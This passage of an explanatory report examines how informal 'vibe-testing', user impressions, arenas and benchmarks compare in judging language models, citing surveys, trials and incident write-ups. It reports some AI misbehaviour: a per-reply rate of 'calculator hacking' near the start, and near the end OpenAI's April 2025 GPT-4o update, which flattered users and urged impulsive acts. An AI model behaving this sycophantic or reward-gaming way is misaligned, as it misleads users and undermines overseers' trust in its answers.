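| 35.2 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The last row uses the per-reply rate of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's deployment study. At that rate, seven in ten testers who each read 1,000 replies would see no case, and a tester would need to read about 8,500 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A tester who sees no case of a fault in 1,000 replies can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about 0.3%, so the fault could still be eight times as common as calculator hacking.

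A tendency that appears in one conversation in five is much easier to find, although seeing it once may not be enough to recognise it as a tendency. The chance of seeing it at least twice in ten conversations is 0.62. If it appears exactly twice, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%, so the tester knows the behaviour occurs but has only a rough idea of how often.

The 20% also has to refer to relevant conversations. Suppose a model gives in to one in five users who wrongly correct it, and only one user in 20 does that. A tester has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault in ten ordinary conversations, but an 89% chance if they wrongly correct the model in all ten. This is probably the best argument for choosing conversations deliberately, since ten chosen ones are about as likely to reveal the fault as 200 ordinary ones. As with any stress test, the result no longer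 shows how often customers will meet the fault, and a tester can only run this test after thinking of it.

### What people do when they vibe-test

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of vibe-testing, began with a survey of 51 volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, nearly all with a technical background. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Among those who answered a later question, 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly better or worse than they expected from its benchmark scores.

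Neither figure describes users in general. The volunteers had chosen to take a survey about vibe-testing, which was introduced as concerning patterns that benchmarks do not capture. Their answers were also milder when they were asked how closely their impressions match published results. On a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6 and fewer than a quarter chose below 4. A respondent could remember one striking mismatch and still find the scores about right most of the time.

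Vibe-testing is less vague than its name suggests. About three-quarters of respondents try tasks from their own work, and two-thirds compare answers from different models. Some 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handles them, and 39% rerun the same prompt to see whether the answer changes. When they judge answers, 92% look for correctness, 59% for clarity, and 41% for fit with their own workflow. But half improvise their prompts each time and only 10% keep a consistent set, so most can't test a new model with the same prompts they used on the last one.

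Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each one named a model, described at least one concrete task and gave a qualitative judgement. The researchers used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, and then checked the results. They used the survey and the comparisons to derive 18 dimensions on which vibe-tests differ.

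| Part of the test | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Input: what the tester asks | Type of task; complexity; real-world setting; the role or audience in the prompt; how much the prompt leaves unsaid; how strict its constraints are; whether it supplies reference material |
| Output: how the tester judges | How the tester compares answers; correctness; clarity; mental effort; tone; fit with the user's work; friction; handling of ambiguity; consistency across runs; trustworthiness; how human the answer feels |

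Two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on a model without either making a mistake. One may have asked for a quick script and the other for a lesson, or both may have asked for a script but only one wanted it explained. A buyer reading a review should look at the prompts before the verdict.

### The same models with different prompts

To find out how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues automated the process. They began with short descriptions of four invented users, such as a student who knows little Python and wants clear explanations. A language model rewrote benchmark problems the way each user might phrase them. Two models answered, and other language models judged the answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges chose based on qualities such as clarity and tone.

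One comparison matched GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker OpenAI model, on 100 short Python problems. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won. The neutral rewrites changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

| Simulated user | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
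| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Correctness explains little of this, because both models solved about 94% of the original problems. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutorial-style ones. Given the original prompts, judges playing a beginner nearly always preferred GPT-OSS-20B. When the prompt asked for explanation, GPT-5.1 became much more competitive. As with Askell's poems, the original prompts had shown the model's default style but little of what else it could do.

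A company's conclusion should depend on how its customers write. A real beginner may well type "write a function that sorts these names" and get the kind of answer behind the first column. The company should test with wording taken from its customers, because a carefully personalised prompt may produce better answers than the customers' own prompts will.

No real user took part in these comparisons, and some of the numbers depend on the setup. Both competing models were among the three judges, though excluding their votes lowers the beginner's 0.77 only to 0.72. There was a larger change when a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 0.04 to 0.40, which did not reverse the result. Adding one to three words to the prompt, as in "write a simple function", raised it only to 0.16. The full rewrites changed the length,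 context, constraints and requested style all at once, so it is unclear which of these mattered most.

Six graduate students also judged a small sample of answers. On the original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the language-model judges 89% of the time. On the personalised prompts, these figures fell to 40% and 50%. The personalised sample had only eight comparisons, and the students found the long answers exhausting, so their judgments are weak evidence against the language-model judges, but they don't support the 0.77 figure either.

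The effect also varied between pairs of models. For the beginner, personalised prompts raised Gemini 3 Pro's win rate against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 48% to 93%, but Qwen3-32B won 54% of its comparisons against Qwen3-14B whether or not the prompts were personalised. The experiment shows that the choice of prompt can reverse which of two models simulated users prefer, but it didn't measure how often this happens with real users.

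### How product teams check a model

A product team has to judge its prompts, search system and interface as well as the model, because its customers depend on all of them. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025. The practitioners worked at organisations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies, on products such as clinical notes, legal research and voice assistants for cars. Most used models that they could access only through an API and could not retrain. The researchers identified ten practices.

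| Practice | Practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting user feedback | 17 | Asking people to think aloud as they use the product |
| Working with domain experts | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
| Working out criteria | 14 | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 | One number that managers can follow |
| Automated tests | 13 | A language model checks answers against their sources |
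| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | A meeting to settle what each team means by quality |
| Vibe checks | 12 | Trying to provoke errors in a prototype |
| Making ad hoc checks reusable | 11 | An internal test platform |
| Arguing for evaluation | 10 | Making a case for funding |
| Documenting methods | 6 | A shared library of prompts |

None of the 19 reported running a general benchmark suite to evaluate a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Several did use leaderboards to narrow down which models to try. This is a sensible use, since benchmarks work best when the differences between models are large.

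Practitioners often began with "vibe checks", a term OpenAI also uses for its staff's informal checks before a release. Only three of the 12 could explain clearly what they did, which is consistent with Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. But some of the checks were quite orderly. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud to hear whether a real person might say them, and scored them out of ten in a spreadsheet. A data scientist used a first round of informal prompts to decide what to look for, then generated many more answers under different settings for users to rate.

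Watching users also corrected the developers' impressions. In one test, the software did something only loosely related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what they wanted. Another team learned from a young Black woman that its chatbot sounded patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed.

That team didn't know what to change. The tone could have come from the prompt, the chatbot's assigned persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of the 19 practitioners described some version of it. Scores did not solve the problem for one practitioner, who asked what the company would do if its product scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how closely answers rest on the source documents. The best reply she got was that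 the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead it to withdraw the product.

The researchers recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This is Askell's method of altering a message and checking the response, applied to a whole system. It takes few runs, but it can miss faults that arise from a combination of settings, because changing any one of them may not help. With six components and two settings for each, a team needs seven runs to try a starting version and every single change, and 64 to try every combination.

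### Whether teams should outgrow vibe checks

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks may be "necessary adaptations" to language models rather than a failure of method. A general-purpose model doesn't come with a test set for any particular product. The same prompt can produce different answers, and users can reasonably disagree about which is best. Teams often can't tell from familiar metrics what to fix, and new evaluation software takes time to learn. The researchers therefore want to make informal checks more systematic, not replace them.

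They contrast this with two earlier studies that treat heavy reliance on manual testing as a problem to solve. One, by Zhou and colleagues (not the group that developed ADeLe), drew on 18 interviews and 61 survey responses from people who worked on text generation before the present boom. It describes evaluation as in an "in-between phase", in which people use every metric they can find but most still trust manual inspection more. The other, by Nahar and colleagues, covers teams at Microsoft, where manual testing took up about 77% of the effort and only 36% of respondents had proper evaluation mechanisms. On this view, teams should replace informal checks with better measures as these appear.

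Teams' continued use of informal checks shows that they haven't found a good replacement, but not that they need these checks. Many of those interviewed in 2025 seemed to want to move on. One called the team's methods "not at all scientific", and 11 were trying to make their checks repeatable. Some of the obstacles could also disappear, such as the effort of learning new software, though disagreement between users about what makes a good answer probably won't. An automated count is clearly better than another round of reading for a fault that a team can already define, such as a broken link. The case for informal checks is strongest earlier, before the team knows what to count.

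### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria for a task, asks the user to mark some answers good or bad, and selects automatic checks that agree with those marks. Nine practitioners who had built on language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets.

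Marking the answers led the practitioners to change the criteria they were marking by. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and it can happen even when the model stays the same. Sometimes the practitioners wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. Another practitioner, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

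People can also agree on a written criterion but mean different things by it. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags, and EvalGen gave two of the practitioners the same check, which looked for the # symbol. One was happy for the model to list #Nike from a tweet as Nike, without the symbol. The other didn't want Nike in the list at all, so the check didn't test for what that person meant.

Users should therefore read some answers before measuring anything. The two practitioners who graded answers before choosing criteria found it very useful, and one who hadn't said that the tool should make everybody "look at at least 20 examples first". Twenty is a reasonable start, but the first list of criteria will be incomplete. A type of failure that affects 10% of answers has an 88% chance of appearing among 20, while one that affects 1% has an 18% chance. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that,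 to score answers, the user also has to compare ones that deserve different scores and see which criteria separate them.

A study of nine people doing one small task cannot show how common criteria drift is, or whether it would stop after a few hours. Shankar and colleagues suspect it would continue, because participants adapted their criteria to the model's outputs. They compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more of their students' work. If they are right, a company that switches models may need to recheck its criteria as well as its scores.

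This adaptation may not always be an improvement. The practitioners who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that the strict version didn't matter, or they may have got used to a model that couldn't meet it. Their marks alone don't show which, so it would help to ask whether they would accept the same lapse from a different model or from a person doing the job.

Shifting standards also make it hard to compare marks from different dates. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a correction for a study in which researchers rated ideas on two occasions, including the same control idea both times. The correction subtracts any change in a participant's rating of the control idea from their later ratings of the AI's ideas. A product team can make a similar check by keeping some old answers and regrading them. Suppose its graders gave the old model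 an average of 6.0 in March and give the new one 7.0 in September. If they now regrade the March answers without seeing their earlier marks and give them 6.8, most of the apparent improvement came from a change in the graders' standards.

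## How accurate impressions from use are

Itzhak and colleagues found that most vibe-testers had encountered a model that felt better or worse than its scores, but such a mismatch doesn't show whether the impression or the scores were right. To find out, researchers have to compare the impression with a separate measurement. The best-known check of this kind tested programmers' estimates of how much time AI was saving them.

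### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

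The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The study measured a 19% increase, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, while the developers would have believed it took 48. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

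The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the difference AI made, probably because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who fixes a bug in 71 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken an hour without it. Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle. Some said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

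The study was small, with 16 developers, and they timed themselves. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including how well the developers knew their projects and how large the projects were. Someone new to a small codebase could well have been faster with the same tools.

The trial shows that people can misjudge a model's effect on their own work, but the same developers' descriptions of the AI were plausible for models of early 2025. They reported that it did worse in large, complex projects and missed things that experienced contributors know without writing them down. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. A company could therefore believe an employee who says that a model ignores the house style and still doubt the same employee's claim that it saves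 a day a week.

### What later measurements changed

The 19% slowdown no longer applies to current AI tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
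| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out the tasks with the largest gains makes the average speed-up look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

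METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The follow-up replaced the old estimate of AI's effect but did not retest how well people judge that effect.

Some evidence suggests that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. That difference is plausible, since AI lets a researcher quickly build a dashboard that wasn't worth building before. But METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions.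 It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

In November 2026, METR tried a design that does not ask anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task, and the ratio doesn't measure how much faster either model is than working without AI. But a company choosing between two models needs this kind of comparison, and it doesn't rely on participants' impressions of their own speed.

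### Guessing what else a model can do

Users also form beliefs about the model itself. Someone who has seen it answer one question well has to guess where else it will do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

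For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind. The changes that did occur were regular enough for a small language model to predict them with an AUROC of 0.81. The model predicted that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

These habits of inference can fail badly with language models. Meta's Llama-2-70B correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after some swaps, then got an almost identical puzzle wrong. It also correctly answered a question about saving and consumption but failed a basic arithmetic question. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

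A more capable model can do worse in practice if users misjudge what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. If a user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, it makes no mistakes. But if the user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and then trusts it with equal amounts of all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

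Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's results, with 1 being a perfect match. For a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who needs 99% confidence, misplaced trust counts much more heavily, and GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. However, the best score in that condition was only 0.392, so the evidence that capable models mislead people more depends on small differences. The expectations also came from the small language model standing in for people, and each was based on a single answer from an AI system, whereas the colleague in the example company has seen thousands.

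It isn't clear that seeing more of a model's answers helps people predict what it will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid 300 Americans to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf in ten economic problems, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet or to give to a stranger. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to choose as they would. Those with more experience of generative AI did not predict better.

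A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices. They projected their own preferences about as strongly as the first group, but their predictions were considerably more accurate, presumably because other people are more like them than GPT-4o is.

He and colleagues provide good evidence that people don't learn to predict a chatbot from general familiarity with chatbots. Their result is less relevant to the colleague, because the participants used AI about two days a week on average, did not know which model they were predicting, and got no feedback during the experiment. Few people ask a chatbot to divide tokens with a stranger, so even heavy users had little relevant practice.

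Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people had more trouble working out an algorithm's objective than predicting its behaviour once they understood the objective. Participants whose idea of the objective fully matched the real one predicted the algorithm's behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, and those with a close match reached 90%. But in every condition except one, which concerned likes, most participants had some other idea of the objective. Working it out is probably harder still with a language model, which has no single objective that a user could write down. Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

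Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than general experience with AI. *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence were a poor guide to whether they were right. Human experts' ratings were a better guide, and models did well on the questions that experts considered easy and predictable. A chemist may therefore have a good idea of which chemistry questions a model will get wrong, even without studying the model.

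Limited evidence suggests that feedback about one model also teaches forecasters something specific to that model. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. The forecasters quickly learned that certain weaker models failed on large prime numbers, and bet heavily against them. But the forecasters were mediocre at predicting newer models on hard questions, where a prediction would be most useful. There were few hard questions, and AI forecasters may not learn as people do.

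Users have an easier task when they can already see the answer, but they still make systematic errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared users' confidence in answers with the models' internal probabilities for those answers. When users saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right than the internal probabilities were. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

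When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, users were better at judging whether the answers were correct. Much of the misplaced trust therefore depended on how the models worded their explanations. A tester could form quite different impressions of two equally accurate models because one of them hedges.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition depends on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for available cues to predict what happens next, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence in an intuition is not a reliable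 sign that it is right. Someone can be expert in one part of a job and not in another.

A deployed model meets the first condition fairly well while its weights and configuration stay the same. Its answers vary, but its tendencies are stable enough to learn. But developers replace models every few months and change configurations in between, so some of what a user has learned goes out of date without warning.

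Programming comes closest to meeting the second condition. Code that doesn't run produces an error within seconds, and a developer may see this dozens of times a day, so an experienced developer's sense of which requests a model will get wrong deserves some trust. But feedback on whether code is easy to maintain may come a year later and reach somebody else. Developers never get feedback on how long the work would have taken without AI, which is probably why those in METR's trial could use the tool for many hours and still misjudge how it affected their speed.

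Users get much worse feedback on personal advice. If someone asks a model whether to leave a job, the consequences of the decision take months to appear, depend on many other things, and can't be compared with those of the other choice. But the user knows immediately whether the answer felt understanding. People who use a model this way can learn to judge its tone while learning little about the quality of its advice. The users who approved of OpenAI's GPT-4o update in an A/B test were judging it on a similar basis.

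Users encounter rare failures too seldom to learn which requests tend to trigger them. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a user who has ten conversations a day will encounter it about once every three years.

### Experts against formulas

Experts with years of practice often predict no better than a simple statistical rule. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), after reviewing about 20 studies of questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour, in which the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. Experts with more experience had no clear advantage over those with less.

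These studies don't show that a company should believe the benchmark and ignore the colleague. They mostly compared two ways of combining the same information, and researchers had fitted many of the rules to real outcomes of the kind they were predicting. Nobody has fitted a benchmark average to the company's outcomes. The classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained on each model's past successes are much closer to Meehl's rules.

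The colleague also has information that no score contains. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. "It can't open our file format" is a fact of that kind. However, Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in a 1989 review, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, that people may find too many such exceptions.

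The most useful lesson is to separate collecting information from combining it. The colleague could mark 50 answers on a few fixed questions, such as whether the facts were right and how long the corrections took. The company would then add up the marks using weights chosen beforehand, instead of asking the colleague for an overall verdict. This still uses the colleague's skill at spotting faults but prevents one memorable answer from deciding the result.

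A first chat with a new model looks a lot like an unstructured interview, and such interviews can mislead the interviewer. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades from background information such as earlier grades, and for some predictions they also interviewed the student. The interviews made their predictions worse. In one condition, the interviewee secretly used a random system to choose answers, and interviewers felt just as confident in the impressions they formed. Participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

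Interviewers can evidently form a coherent impression of someone from noise, and a tester could do the same with a model's first ten replies. But a student in an interview talks about studying, whereas a model asked to fix a bug does the work, so the test is more like giving a job candidate a day's trial. Hands-on testing most resembles an interview when the tester asks the model to describe itself.

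### Asking the model about itself

Researchers have given models personality questionnaires and compared the answers with behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models describe their own traits consistently, but that these descriptions do not consistently predict what the models do in later tasks. When a trait was associated with a behaviour, the association often ran in the opposite direction from the one found in people. Small and medium-sized models matched the human direction about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would produce, and the largest models matched it only sporadically.

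Those questionnaires were written for people, so their questions may not have made sense for a model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items written about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered the items 30 times. The answers were very consistent and grouped into five traits. Separately, 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour.

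The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between models. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, so a model that describes itself as long-winded is somewhat more likely to be long-winded. A tester who asks a model the same question about itself ten times and gets the same answer has learned that its self-description is stable, but hardly anything about how it behaves.

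Contreras also had language models judge the samples. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much more with the AI judges' assessments than with people's (0.53 against 0.18). An AI judge's agreement may therefore add little independent evidence that a model is as responsive as it says.

People and AI judges agreed reasonably well about the behaviour samples, with an average correlation of 0.51. This is modest evidence that impressions from use can be accurate, because people who read what models wrote, rather than what the models wrote about themselves, noticed differences that a separate method also found.

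### Pooling many brief impressions

If one person's impression is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to collect a great many. Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, does this. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. On the scale the arena uses, the probability that model A beats model B is

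1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. The software looks for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. Because the formula links every model through shared opponents, it can rank two models that have never met.

Pooling removes individual noise, such as a careless click or one visitor's dislike of bullet points. It does not remove a taste that most visitors share. Suppose a model's true rate of better answers against a rival is 50%, but voters' fondness for its style adds five percentage points. With n votes, the typical error in its win rate is about

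√(5² + 50²/n)

percentage points, where the second term is the noise. With 100 votes, the error is about 7.1 points. With 10,000 votes it is 5.02, and no number of votes will bring it below five. The narrow confidence interval around such a score describes the noise alone.

Shared tastes affect the rankings. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of the arena, added terms for length and formatting to the ranking formula, and several models changed rank. Length had the largest effect. The correction accounts only for features that are measured, so a flattering or very confident tone may still win votes.

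Developers can also tune a model to the voters' taste. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the high arena rating of an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, but the votes for it were evidence about a model that buyers couldn't get. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when the arena tested it.

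*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested on the arena before the release. A few developers could test several variants in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Such selection inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of ten points, the highest-rated of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points too high on average.

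Developers also had unequal access to voters' data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. It also reports that even limited extra data could improve a model's performance on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. The paper interprets this gain as overfitting to the arena rather than general improvement. The arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and argued that testing before release was open to every developer.

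An arena ranking is still good evidence of which answers many visitors prefer at first sight, and a company building a general chatbot may want to know that. It is weaker evidence for a company whose users depend on correct answers, because visitors often vote on answers they can't check.

### Models do have recognisable signatures

These errors matter because models do have a stable character to learn. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving several models the same prompts and training a classifier to recognise which model wrote each answer. With five well-known chatbots, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For models with the usual training as assistants, it did better than chance from only the first few words or word-pieces of an answer.

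The signatures include more than favourite opening phrases. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) reviews studies of this kind and notes that the signatures persist across prompting conditions. Related work on identifying authors has found that some signatures survive paraphrasing or translation. Users who feel that an answer "sounds like" a certain model may well be responding to a real pattern, as Anthropic's staff probably were when they noticed how often Mythos Preview used the word "wedge".

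A classifier trained on many labelled answers can use patterns that no reader would notice, so its success doesn't prove that people can tell models apart. Recognising a model's style is also a different skill from knowing when the model is wrong. The colleague could test both in an afternoon. To test recognition, someone else prepares 50 unlabelled answers from two models, matched for topic, and the colleague says which model wrote each. Someone guessing would get about 25 right on average, and 32 or more only about 3% of the time. To test the second skill, the colleague predicts which answers contain mistakes before anyone checks them. The company should give more weight to this second result, because its customers will be relying on the answers.

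## Incidents in which users and measurements disagreed

Between April 2025 and July 2026, people using OpenAI's or Anthropic's products noticed something wrong on four occasions while the available test results looked good. In each case the developer or an outside tester later published an explanation, so readers can check both the users' impressions and the tests. The first incident began with newly trained weights, and the other three came from configuration changes.

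### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company had reviewed the update. It ran the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", talking to the model at length. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used the product.

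The results on the datasets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The release process also included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update.

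Employees gave the testers more credit in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a 2025 New York Times investigation that the Khaleej Times reprinted. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the problem, at least among themselves, and OpenAI's mistake was in how it handled their warning.

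The A/B test's measurements were probably accurate. Employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the test was a poor check on this update, which had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with users will do well on such a test, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was sound.

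OpenAI had also found that each change in the update looked beneficial when tested separately. It initially assessed that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, which testing one change at a time can miss.

After two days of watching feedback and internal signals, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat faults in behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to announce small updates with their known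 limitations.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule vibe checks. Willison is right about this case, but whether vibe checks should generally prevail depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so their unease would be justified less than a quarter of the time. That is too seldom to justify cancelling every such update, but often enough to justify delaying each one for a few days while someone asks the testers for examples and turns them into a test.

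### Claude, August to September 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude did not show the decline in quality that users were reporting. The complaints had started early in the month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic investigated. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

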